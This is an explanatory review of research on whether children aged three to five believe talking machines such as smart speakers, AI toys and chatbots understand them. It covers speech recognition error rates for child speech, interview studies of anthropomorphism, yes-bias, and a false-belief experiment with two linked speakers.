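# Young children's belief that talking machines understand them, and its effects on trust and frustration

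## What a talking machine does with a child's speech, and what a child takes it to do

Conversational agents are machines that take part in spoken or written dialogue. Young children mostly meet them as voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, which respond to spoken commands and often come in a smart speaker. They also meet talking toys and social robots, which have a body and often a face. Older talking toys use scripted lines. Generative AI toys use a large language model (a program that composes text by predicting what is likely to come next) to produce a new reply each time. None of these machines requires reading or typing, so children who cannot yet spell can use them. In a survey cited in Lovato's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, 59% of parents of children aged two to eight said that their children used a voice assistant.

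Children aged three to five often believe that talking machines hear them, understand them and mean something by their replies. But the machine often picks up only part of a sentence, gives an irrelevant reply or doesn't reply at all. A child who overestimates the machine may believe it or confide in it too readily, and may think it is ignoring them when it has a technical failure. The research is uneven, and many studies recruited children aged five to ten, so their results are weak evidence about three-year-olds.

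### What children credit the machine with

Overattribution of understanding means crediting a machine with more language skill, intention or attentiveness than it has. A child may believe that the machine knows what her words mean, that it wants something or means something by what it says, or that it is listening to her and cares what she says.

How wrong a child is about a talking machine depends on the machine and on what she believes about it. Language skill comes in degrees, and a toy that runs on a large language model can use the word "raisin" quite well. The child is more likely to be wrong about a particular occasion, when she assumes that the toy heard the word or can tell which raisin she is pointing at. She is further from the truth if she believes the toy is attentive, because its microphone can be on without the toy taking any interest in what she says.

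Kim, Druga and colleagues (2022), in *Examining voice assistants in the context of children's speech*, recorded 28 children aged five to ten. Their examples show how children can attribute human qualities to a device. A child told a speaker "I like to slide", which only an interested listener would want to know. The question "What is your favorite animal?" assumes that the device has preferences. A child who asked the age of "the character from Teen Titans" left the device to work out which character. The researchers judged that 32% of the utterances they analysed for form ascribed human properties to the device.

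Talk like this is weak evidence of belief, though, because children also ask silly questions for fun or to see what happens. Kim and colleagues attributed 7% of the free conversation to children testing what the device knew. One six-year-old girl in Lovato's study taught a smart speaker the names of her family and her dog, then asked for such details several times a day, 66 questions in all. Lovato interpreted this as checking whether the device still remembered, which suggests that the girl did not simply assume it knew her.

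Trust can also be epistemic or social. Epistemic trust is willingness to accept what a source says as true, and social trust is willingness to confide in a partner and to expect care or loyalty from it. Five-year-olds in Lovato's interviews already had rules about where to get information. One boy took questions about soccer to his grandfather and other questions to a parent or teacher. Another, asked how grown-ups find things out, answered "By asking Siri." We can't tell from these remarks whether either boy would tell Siri a secret. It seems natural to expect children to have more epistemic trust in a machine they think is knowledgeable and more social trust in one they think is attentive, but that is a hypothesis, and a child could easily confide in a toy while doubting what it says.

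### What a preschooler brings to a conversation

By three, most children can take turns in talk, answer a question and repeat themselves when an adult asks "What?". Repeating themselves in this way is a simple form of repair, which means fixing a breakdown in communication. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the literature, children typically produce most speech sounds clearly by five, have a solid grasp of sentence structure and know a lot of words.

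In *Who Said What (WSW 2.0)?*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) put recorders on teachers and on children aged 2.8 to 4.6 in American preschool classrooms, and human experts transcribed samples of the recordings. The children's utterances averaged 3.6 words. A child spoke within 2.5 seconds of 39% of the teachers' questions, and a teacher spoke that soon after about a third of the children's utterances. So preschoolers are used to a fair amount of silence from people too, at least in a busy room.

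Children are slower to develop a sense of what the listener does not know. Around age four, many begin to grasp that another person can believe something false. Psychologists test this with a false-belief task, which asks the child to predict what someone will do when that person's information is out of date. The same ability helps a speaker decide how much to spell out. Lovato names limits in this ability as one reason the five- to eight-year-olds in her study left context out of their questions, and younger children have less of it. A parent fills in the missing context by looking where the child is looking, which most smart speakers cannot do.

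### One sentence, from microphone to loudspeaker

Sun and colleagues recorded a child saying, "Oh a raisin is in there." Suppose a four-year-old girl says this to a smart speaker in a kitchen while the tap is running and her brother is talking.

The machine must first detect speech. Most smart speakers do nothing until their software picks up a wake word such as "Alexa", so if a child forgets the word, or continues before the device is ready, it misses all or part of her sentence. Kim and colleagues had to instruct their participants, who were five and older, to say the wake word and wait for a blue light before each question. The software must then separate the child's voice from the sounds of the tap and her brother, and decide when she has finished, usually by waiting for a silence. If she says "Oh" and stops to peer into the box, the software may treat the silence as the end of her turn.

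Home recordings make this step difficult. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review of software for analysing family audio, lists noise, overlapping voices and echo among the obstacles, and warns that noise-removal models trained on adult speech would probably discard many infant vocalisations. Software also undercounted preschoolers' utterances in the classroom samples of Sun and colleagues, where experts counted 1,720 and the software 1,317, or 23% fewer. The shortfall for teachers was 13%. The software had probably merged some neighbouring child utterances, since the ones it counted were longer on average.

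Next, speech recognition turns the sound into text. In the classroom study, the recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed the raisin sentence as "Oh, raisins." Small children's speech is difficult for such software. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) attributes this to greater acoustic variability, irregular pronunciation and resonant frequencies that shift as the vocal tract grows. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found markedly higher error rates for children than for the adults they were talking to, and put this down to children's less stable articulation and to a recogniser trained mostly on adults.

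Recognisers also have trouble with short utterances, which preschoolers produce often. They use neighbouring words to identify an unclear one, which they can't do when a child says only one word. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) tested four recognisers and found notably high error rates for the younger age groups and for single-word utterances.

Then the machine composes a reply. A conventional voice assistant tries to match the text to a request that its makers planned for. "Oh, raisins" matches almost nothing, so the girl might get an apology or a fact about dried fruit. A large language model can continue from almost any text, and might cheerfully ask whether she likes raisins. That would pass as conversation, and she would have no sign that most of her sentence was missing from the transcript. Even with a perfect transcript, a smart speaker without a camera could not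 identify the box that "in there" refers to. Lovato's logs contain real cases of this kind, such as a five-year-old boy's "What the heck is that?"

Last, a synthetic voice speaks the reply. This step seldom fails technically, so a wrong answer sounds as clear and friendly as a right one. A person who had only half heard the child would probably hesitate or frown. The child may still not understand the reply. A five-year-old girl in Lovato's study asked whether unicorns exist and got a joke for adults, that they are everywhere, "even in the tech industry". Another five-year-old asked four times over three days how paper is made, and got instructions for paper aeroplanes once and the same passage about wood pulp three times.

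### How often the words come out wrong

Engineers measure recognition by word error rate. They count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words (N) the person really said:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The raisin sentence has six words. The software kept "Oh", changed "raisin" to "raisins" and dropped "a", "is", "in" and "there". That is one substitution and four deletions, so the error rate is 5/6, or 83%. Insertions can push the rate past 100%. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, a report by Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz on a 2026 competition in children's speech recognition, gives an example in which "firetruck" was transcribed as "why do not you wear", which is five errors on one word, or 500%.

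The error rate counts every word equally, so it is a rough guide to whether the meaning survived. The transcript "Oh, raisins" keeps the topic despite an error rate of 83%. When the mother of a boy in Lovato's study asked a speaker for the name of the gas in the freezer, the transcript had "gods" for "gas". Only one word in nine was wrong, an error rate of 11%, but the question could not be recovered from the transcript.

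Current speech recognisers do poorly with preschool children. Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, tested a large English recogniser from Nvidia on recordings of children. Without any adjustment for child speech, it got 58.2% of words wrong at ages three to four and 34.2% at five to seven. Training small add-on modules on child speech reduced these error rates to about 37% and 15%. The open model that the competition organisers built from the winning entries did somewhat better, with error rates of 31% at three to four, 11% at five to seven and 5% at twelve and over, according to DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* page. Flasterstein and colleagues put the error rates of the best systems for adult speech below 10%.

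Age does not explain all of that gap. Li's youngest group, only 13 children in the test set, spoke partly in single words, while the eight- to eleven-year-olds mostly read longer passages aloud. The unadjusted recogniser got 14.7% of words wrong for those readers and 41.1% for children of twelve and over. The older children are very unlikely to be harder to understand, but their recordings were all of single words. Error rates can be high for adults too. Flasterstein and colleagues mention a benchmark in which they ranged from 11% to over 60% for commercial products on difficult conversation.

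Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between children and adults in the same rooms. Whisper's word error rate was 23.8% for the children, double the 11.9% for their teachers but well below Li's figure for roughly the same ages. The conditions favored Whisper. Each speaker wore a microphone, and for 75 of the 210 minutes the experts made their reference transcript by correcting a copy of Whisper's, which would tend to make the two more alike.

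A toy on the floor has a harder task than any of these tests, because it must transcribe speech as it arrives and in noise. *Voice-Controlled Scratch* describes live transcription as usually less accurate than processing a finished recording. The competition's winning entry had an error rate of about 19% across the public test data and about 48% on the noisy classroom part. From these numbers, I would estimate that a recogniser gets roughly a quarter to a half of a three- or four-year-old's words wrong in ordinary conditions, and perhaps more if nobody has tuned it for children.

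### Right words, no answer

Two older studies of school-age children show that a device can recognise a child's question and still fail to answer it. Lovato placed a Google Home Mini in the homes of 40 families with a child between five and eight for about two weeks, and analysed the logs of 38. The children asked it 2,587 questions. The device transcribed about 90% of them correctly and fully answered about 50%. Another 8% got a partial answer, 14% got an answer to something else, and 22% got a refusal such as "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that."

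Of every 100 questions, the device misrecognized about 10 and transcribed roughly 40 others correctly without fully answering them. In Lovato's counts by age, the share transcribed correctly but not fully answered was between 40% and 43% at every age from five to eight. The device fully answered a smaller share of the five-year-olds' questions (42%) than of the older children's, almost entirely because it transcribed fewer of them correctly (82%). The study included only ten five-year-olds, and they were its only children of preschool age.

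Some of the failed questions were oddly worded. A five-year-old girl asked, "How far can English count?", possibly meaning how far one can count in English. Other questions depended on the previous exchange. A five-year-old boy asked how a freezer works, heard about a refrigerant that turns from liquid to gas, and asked, "What's the name of the gas?" The device treated this as a new question and offered a passage about oxygen and carbon dioxide. The boy had assumed that the device was still following the conversation, as an adult would have been. *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, the shorter published paper by Lovato, Piper and Wartella on the 18 families with five- and six-year-olds, likewise reports that only half of the answers addressed the question directly.

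Kim and colleagues reached a similar figure in a different setting. In free conversation with an Amazon Echo, their five- to ten-year-olds produced 516 utterances. Of these, 261 (51%) got a correct response, 72 (14%) were transcribed wrongly, and 183 (35%) were transcribed correctly but did not get a correct response. Another part of the study better separated this second kind of failure from transcription errors. Children made up requests for an imaginary assistant, and a researcher later read each one aloud to an Echo Dot until the transcript was perfect. Even then, only 53% of the 262 requests got a response that was correct or at least informative, such as an explanation of why the device could not help. In one failure, "Count by fives" started a music station based on a song of that name.

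In the same study, the device perfectly transcribed 20% of the set phrases recited by five-year-olds and 78% of those recited by ten-year-olds. The figure for five-year-olds has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that it is based on very few children. In free conversation the age difference disappeared, perhaps because children chose words they could say well and adjusted to the device's feedback.

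Both studies tested assistants from around 2019, so their answer rates are out of date. A large language model can keep track of earlier turns in a conversation and could probably answer the freezer question today. Speech recognition for three- and four-year-olds has improved less, judging by the 2026 error rates. If that is right, the typical failure is changing from an open refusal to a fluent reply to misheard words, which is harder for a small child to notice.

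### Products, prototypes and hidden operators

The kind of system that produces the voice limits what a study can show. Lovato used a commercial product, so the results reflect what families actually used, including its misrecognitions. However, researchers cannot control a commercial product's errors, and its maker may change it a month later. With a research prototype, a team can vary one feature, such as whether the agent's replies depend on what the child said, and hold the rest steady, but the result may describe a machine that no shop sells.

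In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls the machine while the child believes it is acting on its own. The operator can understand a mumbled sentence that a speech recogniser could not, or stage a misunderstanding at the same point for every child. The method is therefore useful for finding out what children believe about a talking machine and how they react to a given failure. It cannot show how often real machines fail, and a child who confides in a robot operated by a competent adult is understood better than they would be by the toys on sale.

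## Asking children whether a machine thinks, feels and understands

The simplest way to find out what a child believes about a talking machine is to ask. In interviews, most preschoolers say that a voice assistant is smart and listens to them, and many say that it has feelings. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to nonhuman things. But a four-year-old who says yes doesn't always believe it. She may be playing along, or she may be unsure and say yes because an adult asked.

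### What preschoolers say about a smart speaker

Druga, Breazeal and colleagues (2017), in *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?*, let 26 children play with Alexa, Google Home, a small wheeled robot called Cozmo and a tablet chatbot called Julie. Twelve were three or four years old and fourteen were between six and ten. After 15 minutes with a machine, each child played a game with ten questions about it, on topics such as trust, intelligence and personality. For each question, two monsters gave different opinions, and the child put a sticker near the monster they agreed with.

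Most of the children judged the machines friendly and truthful, but the age groups disagreed about how intelligent the machines were. Of the three- and four-year-olds who rated Alexa, 60% thought it was less smart than they were and 20% thought it was smarter. All the older children who rated it thought it was smarter. Older children often linked intelligence to information. One seven-year-old, who knew a lot about sloths, ranked Google above Alexa because only Google could answer her question about them.

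These numbers come from very few children. The younger group's percentages for Alexa are all multiples of 20, which suggests that about five children answered. The three- and four-year-olds also had trouble talking to the voice agents, so some may have thought Alexa was not very smart because it kept failing to understand them.

In *Learning with Conversational Agents*, Xu (2020) studied 28 children aged three to six, with an average age of 4.7. Xu also published the study with Mark Warschauer. The children each spent about 40 minutes with a Google Home Mini, first answering questions about themselves, then listening to an interactive story and finally talking freely. An experimenter then interviewed them and asked them to draw the device.

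Nearly all the children said that the speaker was smart (26 of 28), could talk (26), listened (25) and remembered their conversation well (24). Fewer said that it felt emotion (19) or could like someone as a friend (18), and only seven said that it could see. When the experimenter asked what they had been talking to, 16 named an artefact such as a machine or a phone, and five said it was human. The other seven gave answers that fit neither category, such as "a sound we can't see". At least 14 children therefore said that the speaker felt emotion without calling it human, so some young children will evidently say that something has feelings even when they know it is a machine.

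The children's reasons are more informative than the totals. One child said that Google was smart "because it always talks back to me". Xu had programmed the speaker to reply even when the software could not make sense of what a child said. If this happened when a child named her favourite colour, the speaker said, "Great choice! That is my favorite color too." The child could not tell this from a reply to words the software had recognised, so a failure to understand her could look like evidence of understanding. Another child thought the speaker had a good memory because it "just repeated what I told her". Xu suggests that designers use both techniques, since children took them as signs of intelligence. That may keep a conversation going, but it also hides mistakes from the child.

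When the children talked about feelings, they often referred to their own behaviour. One thought Google liked her because she had been nice to it. Another thought it might have been sad because she had stopped paying attention to the story. The second child overattributed attentiveness as well as emotion, since she assumed the device notices whether a child is listening and minds if she isn't.

### Why Alexa might get upset but not hungry

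Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 children aged four to eleven about Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum and a 58 cm humanoid robot called Nao. Each year of age had 15 to 19 children, so only about a quarter of the sample was four or five. The children watched a video of each machine lasting about 20 seconds, then answered questions such as "Does Alexa have feelings, like happy and sad?" A child who said yes was asked whether it was a little bit, a medium amount or a lot, for a score from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

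The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. For example, if the children who say that a machine feels pain also tend to say that it gets hungry, the two questions will probably belong to the same factor. Across the three machines, there were three factors:

- *Experience* covered physical and emotional reactions, such as hunger, pain, fear and feeling a tickle.
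- *Mind* covered thinking, knowing good from bad, and choosing to move or talk.
- *Moral treatment* covered whether it was wrong to hit the machine or yell at it.

Each question has a loading on each factor, which works roughly like a correlation. A loading near 1 means that answers to the question follow the factor closely. These are some of the loadings for Alexa:

| Question about Alexa | Experience | Mind |
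|---|---:|---:|
| Gets hungry | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Feels pain | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Gets scared | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Has feelings | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gets upset | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Thinks | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Children who said that Alexa could think were more likely to say that it had feelings and got upset, but their answers about hunger and pain were less closely related to these answers. For the Roomba, children's answers about feelings went mainly with their answers about hunger and pain. Flanagan and colleagues explain the difference by what the machines do. Alexa talks and responds to people but has no moving body, so a child can imagine that it thinks and has emotions but doesn't get hungry. They compare this to how children think about God or spirits, which can also think without an ordinary body. The Roomba, by contrast, moves around and bumps into things but doesn't hold a conversation.

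Loadings show which answers go together, not how many children said yes. Duke University's *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend*, a news article about the study, quotes a researcher as saying that "children will say that the Alexa can think", but the average scores were modest. On the mind factor, Alexa scored 1.06 out of 3, close to "a little bit", compared with 1.19 for Nao and 0.66 for the Roomba. On experience, Nao scored 0.83 and the Roomba 0.35, and Alexa did not differ significantly from the Roomba. On average, children credited Alexa with a little thought and even less physical experience.

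The moral scores were higher, between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three machines. This is weak evidence that children think the machines can suffer. One ten-year-old said it was wrong to yell because the microphone sensors might break, while another said the robot would feel really sad. The two answers count equally towards moral treatment, but only the second is about the machine's feelings.

Flanagan and colleagues also asked children about choice. In one story, Alexa was answering questions and said something that made a person cry. Only 24% of the children thought Alexa had done this on purpose, but 79% thought it could have chosen not to. One might judge a well-meaning person who said the wrong thing in roughly the same way.

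### What changes with age

In Flanagan's study, attributions of mind fell by an average of 0.16 points per year of age. If we apply this trend to Alexa's average score, a four-year-old would give it about 1.6 and an eleven-year-old about 0.5. Scores for experience fell by 0.18 to 0.25 points a year, depending on the machine, and scores for moral treatment fell by 0.14. Older children were also less likely to say that a machine could choose to act against its programming. The study compared children of different ages at one time and did not follow the same children as they grew older.

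Children's judgements of whether each machine was more like a computer or a person did not change significantly with age. Children of all ages placed Alexa near the computer end, at 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 5. The decline with age is therefore mostly in the belief that a computer can think and feel. In Xu's smaller sample, all the six-year-olds described the speaker as a technological object, while the three- to five-year-olds gave mixed answers.

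The older children in Druga's study rated Alexa as smarter, but I don't think this conflicts much with the results above. A nine-year-old can call a speaker smart because it has access to a lot of facts, and still deny that it has feelings or knows what she means. Asking children whether a speaker is smart is therefore a poor way to find out whether they think it understands them.

Several things could cause the decline. Older children might know more about how machines work, or become less willing to attribute minds to anything that isn't human, including animals. They have also had more time to see devices fail. Flanagan and colleagues found no significant effect of exposure to technology, but they only counted the types of device each child had encountered and did not ask how often or in what ways the child used them.

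### Fluffo the red panda

The studies above used scripted or conventional voice assistants. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a large language model, to run an animated red panda called Fluffo. They recruited 23 children aged five and six, only two of whom had used an AI chatbot before. Each child drew a picture with a parent and then told stories about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes each. The children did one session with Fluffo alone and one with the parent alone, in an order that varied between children, and then a final session with both. A researcher checked Fluffo's replies before the computer spoke them.

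After the sessions, the children answered the Attribution of Mental States questionnaire about Fluffo and about their parent. The questionnaire has 25 yes/no questions, five each on perception, emotion, intentions and desires, imagination, and knowledge. The knowledge questions include some about understanding and learning. Each yes earns a point, so scores in each area run from 0 to 5. More than half of the children had missing data for intentions and desires, so the researchers dropped that area and the study has no results on whether children thought Fluffo wanted anything.

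In the remaining areas, Fluffo scored 4.4 for knowledge, 4.0 for perception, 3.7 for imagination and 3.6 for emotion. Parents scored between 4.6 and 5.0 in all four. The children thus rated Fluffo below a parent, but the difference was fairly small, especially for knowledge. The perception score contrasts with Xu's result, in which only a quarter of children said that a smart speaker could see. Fluffo's eyes and expressive face probably made seeing more plausible, though the children were also older and the questions were different.

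#### What the brain measure adds

During the sessions, the children wore a cap that measured brain activity with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). The cap shines near-infrared light through the scalp and detects changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. Active areas usually receive more oxygenated blood. The main result concerned the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the upper forehead often active when people think about what someone else knows or intends.

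Children who gave Fluffo higher scores for perception had more activity in this area when they were alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68). When the parent joined in, the correlation reversed, to −0.66. The correlation was not significant when children were with only the parent. Kim, Chin and colleagues suggest that children who thought Fluffo could perceive them worked harder to interpret it, and that a parent made this easier by explaining replies or fixing misunderstandings.

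This is possible, but the study is weak evidence that parents had this effect. The session with both partners always came last, when the children were more used to Fluffo and probably more tired. The two correlations are also less independent than they appear. The researchers measured activity in each session against the average of all three. If a child's values are *a* with Fluffo, *p* with the parent and *b* with both, this means that

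*a* + *p* + *b* ≈ 0

So if *p* is unrelated to the perception score, a positive correlation for *a* more or less requires a negative one for *b*. The baseline might explain most of the reversal. Showing that a parent's presence reduced the activity would require a different baseline and sessions in varied order.

Another problem is that the brain analysis included at most 18 children. With so few, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo also reported feeling more scared at the end, but the researchers asked about mood only once, after all three sessions, and did not correct this exploratory result for the number of comparisons. The average fear rating was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, so most children were not scared at all.

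Even a large, well-controlled study of this kind could not identify a belief from brain activity. The same area might become active because a child believes that Fluffo has a mind, because she is pretending that it does, or because she is puzzled by an odd reply. Making up a story, as she was doing, might also activate it, since that usually involves thinking about what the characters want. Brain activity is still useful as a check on the interview, because random answers would be unlikely to correlate with a measurement taken beforehand. If the result holds up, it suggests that the answers reflect some real difference between children, though not necessarily a difference in belief.

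Neither the perception scores nor the other scores were significantly related to how often children took turns with Fluffo or which partner they preferred. Children took turns about four and a half times as often with a parent alone as with Fluffo alone, but eight of 19 named the session with Fluffo alone as their favourite, while four named the one with the parent alone.

### Knowing it is a machine and treating it as a friend

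Evidence about chatbots is growing quickly, but mostly for older children. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, July 2026) is a systematic review of 35 studies of people under 18. The studies concentrated on ages six to twelve, and twelve was the most studied age. Jayathilake and Ma identify ages two to six as a significant gap.

In 20 of the studies, children formed some kind of social tie with a chatbot, treating it as a friend, a teacher or even a parental figure. In 12, they explained its failures in human terms, saying for example that a silent chatbot was hungry, tired or dead. Eight studies reported what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". A child might say that a chatbot is "programmed by humans" and still ask about its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma interpret this as a suspension of disbelief, in which children knowingly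 go along with a social illusion.

The reviewers also conclude that dual consciousness is largely absent in the youngest children, which would leave them the least protected. The evidence for this is thin. With so few studies of preschoolers, an outcome can be missing because nobody looked for it. The reviewers also assigned each study to every developmental stage its age range touched, so a finding about the youngest stage may come from a study of mostly older children. Some studies they placed in that stage did find children who saw a chatbot as made by humans yet able to think for itself. Similarly, Xu's three- to six-year-olds called the speaker a machine and said that it had feelings. These children may still lack a clear sense of which parts are illusion.

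### Belief, pretence and testing

The three- and four-year-olds in Druga's study asked Alexa "what is your favorite color" and how old it was. Druga and colleagues thought the children were trying to understand Alexa as if it were a person. But a child might ask about Alexa's favourite colour because she believes it has one, because she is pretending, as she might when asking a teddy bear whether it wants more tea, or because she doesn't know whether Alexa has favourites and wants to find out. Affection, such as young children in London showed an AI soft toy called Gabbo, is similarly ambiguous.

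Researchers disagree about how much of this is play. Jayathilake and Ma describe a suspension of disbelief, which is close to pretence. Festerling and Siraj, whose theoretical work the review discusses, argue that children's anthropomorphism is more than an "as-if" game or a playful error. In their view, children who grow up with machines that combine human and non-human qualities may develop a different understanding of what it means to be human.

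There is good evidence that older children play with the social side of these machines. University of Washington's *Alexa, Siri make kids bossier* (2021) describes an experiment in which a conversational agent taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" when they wanted it to speak faster. Most of them later used the word with their parents, as a joke about acting like a robot. But when a researcher spoke slowly to them, they rarely used it and often waited politely, so they seemed to know when talking as if to a machine was out of place. We don't know whether three-year-olds would make the same distinction.

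Children also commonly test the machine. A six-year-old in Flanagan's study explained why Alexa could not get upset: "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that'". The child's conclusion was sensible, but this kind of test only works if the machine gives true answers. Xu's speaker told children that it shared their favourite colour, and Fluffo's introduction encouraged them to ask about its favourite food. A child who tests such a machine will get evidence that it has preferences. If she later tells an interviewer that it does, she may be repeating what it told her, which is as much a mistake about whether to trust the machine as about minds.

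Changes over time in the personal questions children ask machines are another kind of evidence. Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007), in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School*, found that schoolchildren at first asked a robot many personal questions, including some about its feelings, but asked fewer as the weeks passed. Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) found a similar change among children aged eight to ten who used a generative AI chatbot. They began with questions like "Do you go to school?" and moved towards requests for information and help.

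Some researchers take this decline as tentative support for play and curiosity. They argue that if the children really saw the machine as a social being, they would have asked more personal questions as they got to know it. I find this only partly convincing, because people also stop asking a new acquaintance where she went to school once they know the answer. A child who believes the robot has a favourite colour has no reason to ask again after learning it, and neither does a child who was testing the robot and has reached a conclusion. The decline does suggest that novelty prompts many of these questions, so a researcher who counts them in a single first session will probably overestimate how socially children treat the machine later. But it doesn't show what the children believed when they asked. Since all of them were of school age, it shows even less about four-year-olds, who may keep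 asking a question they enjoy.

Observing what a child does with Alexa's answers would be more useful. If Alexa says its favourite colour is blue, a researcher could see whether the child chooses blue paper for its birthday card, and whether she is surprised if it says green the next day. She could choose the blue paper in play, but real surprise is harder to explain as pretence.

### When "yes" is the easy answer

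Young children sometimes say yes to a question regardless of its content, a tendency called yes-bias. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that their yes/no questions can't distinguish this bias from belief. The same problem affects Xu's questions about the speaker's abilities and the entire questionnaire about Fluffo.

Only seven of the 28 children in Xu's study said that the speaker could see, so the children did not say yes to everything. This does not rule out yes-bias on other questions, because a child can see that the speaker has no eyes and so has a reason to say no. Yes-bias is likely to matter most when a child is unsure, and whether a speaker feels emotion is much harder to check.

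A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let *s* be the share of children who sincerely believe that the speaker feels emotion, and suppose that all the others are unsure and say yes with probability *g*. The share who say yes is then

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

In Xu's study this share was 68%. If unsure children said yes half the time, only 36% of the group would need to hold the belief, or 20% if unsure children said yes 60% of the time. The share who hold the belief could also be higher than 68%, if some believers said no or "I don't know". The answers about being smart are stronger evidence, because 93% said yes, and guessing alone would hardly ever produce that.

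Yes-bias could also explain part of the decline with age, if younger children say yes more readily, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. In Flanagan's study, children chose whether it was "okay" or "not okay" to hit a machine, and whether the machine "had to" do something or "could choose" to do otherwise. These weren't yes-or-no questions, and the answers still changed with age in the same direction. Children also gave Alexa and Nao higher scores for mind than the Roomba, which they wouldn't have done if they were saying yes to everything.

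Researchers can reduce the problem by changing the questions. Druga's monster game avoids yes-or-no answers, although a small child may still choose the monster she likes the look of. Xu's open question about what the children were talking to gives them nothing to agree with. Asking the same questions about an ordinary object, such as a lamp or a radio, would also help. If a four-year-old says that a lamp has feelings, the same answer about Alexa probably doesn't tell us much about how she sees Alexa. Neither the three interview studies nor the Fluffo study included such an object. Researchers can also ask children to predict what a machine will do, as in an experiment where children guessed which song a smart speaker would choose.

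## The two smart speakers with the same name: a false-belief experiment

A child who has to predict what a machine will do can't just say yes to please an adult. In *Theory of AI Mind* (2023), Dietz, Outa and colleagues asked adults and children aged three to eight to make such predictions. In their videos, a man tells one smart speaker his favourite song, tells a second speaker a different one, and then asks the first to play his favourite. Most adults expected the first speaker to use what he had told the second. Children from about five expected it to use only what he had told it directly, as a person would.

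A child who thinks a speaker is a mindless gadget would give the same answer if she didn't know that such devices can share data. The children's answers therefore don't show that they thought each speaker had a mind of its own.

### How a false-belief task works

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the ball. To get this right, the child has to set aside what she knows and reason from what Sally believes. Younger children usually choose the box.

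Children typically become able to report others' false beliefs between the ages of three and five, according to *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (Smith-Flores and Feigenson, 2021). Their answers also depend on how they interpret the question. In *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar story in which a boy called Maxi goes out to play and his mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. They argue that the adult's question about where Maxi will look is ambiguous, and that children under four, who see the adult as a teacher, may misjudge what the adult wants to know. For example, a child might think the adult is asking where Maxi *should* look, and helpfully name the cupboard with the chocolate in it.

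### Two women or two speakers called Paisia

Dietz and colleagues made two versions of their videos. In one, a man called Scotty talks to two women, both named Paisia, who look quite different from each other. In the other, he talks to two Google Home speakers, also both named Paisia, which differ in shape, size and colour but have the same voice. The researchers invented the name because it had to suit both a person and a device. Each participant saw only one version, and the script was the same in both:

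1. In a home office, Scotty asks the first Paisia whether it remembers his name, and it does. He says that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". Paisia promises to remember this and plays the song when he asks for his favourite.
2. In the dining room, Scotty has the same conversation with the second Paisia, except that he says, "actually, my favorite song is The Itsy-Bitsy Spider". This Paisia plays "Spider".
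3. Scotty returns to the office and asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. The video stops before Paisia responds, and the participant has to say which song this Paisia will play.

The researchers varied which song and which room came first. For simplicity, "Wheels" is the first song and "Spider" the second in what follows.

The correct prediction depends on where the information is stored:

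| | First woman remembers | Second woman remembers | Linked speakers' shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the office conversation | Wheels | Nothing yet | Wheels |
| After the dining-room conversation | Wheels | Spider | Spider |

The first woman has heard only about "Wheels", so she should play it. Her information is out of date, like Sally's. But two linked speakers can draw on one record kept on a company's servers. What Scotty says in the dining room updates that record, so the speaker in the office should play "Spider".

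### What adults and children predicted

The first experiment tested 57 adults, with an average age of 38. Those who saw the women mostly chose "Wheels", and those who saw the speakers mostly chose "Spider". The 95% confidence interval for the share choosing "Wheels" had a lower bound of 64% among adults who saw the women and an upper bound of 35% among those who saw the speakers. Adults with two or more speakers at home did not answer detectably differently from the others, but there were only 13 of them.

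The second experiment tested 131 children aged three to eight, with an average age of six. They watched the same videos over Zoom while an experimenter read the questions aloud. After each of the first two scenes, the experimenter checked that the child could say which song Scotty had named, and the researchers excluded children who couldn't. The children also heard a storybook with three standard false-belief questions.

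Among children who saw the women, those who did better on the standard questions were more likely to choose "Wheels" (a correlation of 0.66). This suggests that the Paisia story works as a false-belief task, at least when the Paisias are people. But both measures probably improve with age, so some of the correlation would appear even if the tasks had nothing else in common. The paper gives no correlation adjusted for age, but we can estimate one using the standard formula:

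adjusted *r* = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here *a* and *b* are the correlations between age and each of the two measures. The adjusted correlation would be 0.55 if *a* and *b* were both 0.5, and 0.47 if they were both 0.6. Either would still be substantial.

Older children were significantly more likely to choose "Wheels" (*p* = 0.02). Dietz and colleagues had thought that older children with several speakers at home might start to answer like adults, choosing "Spider" for the speakers and "Wheels" for the women. They found no significant evidence of this (*p* = 0.82), though in their graph, children with and without several speakers at home began to differ in their answers about speakers after age seven.

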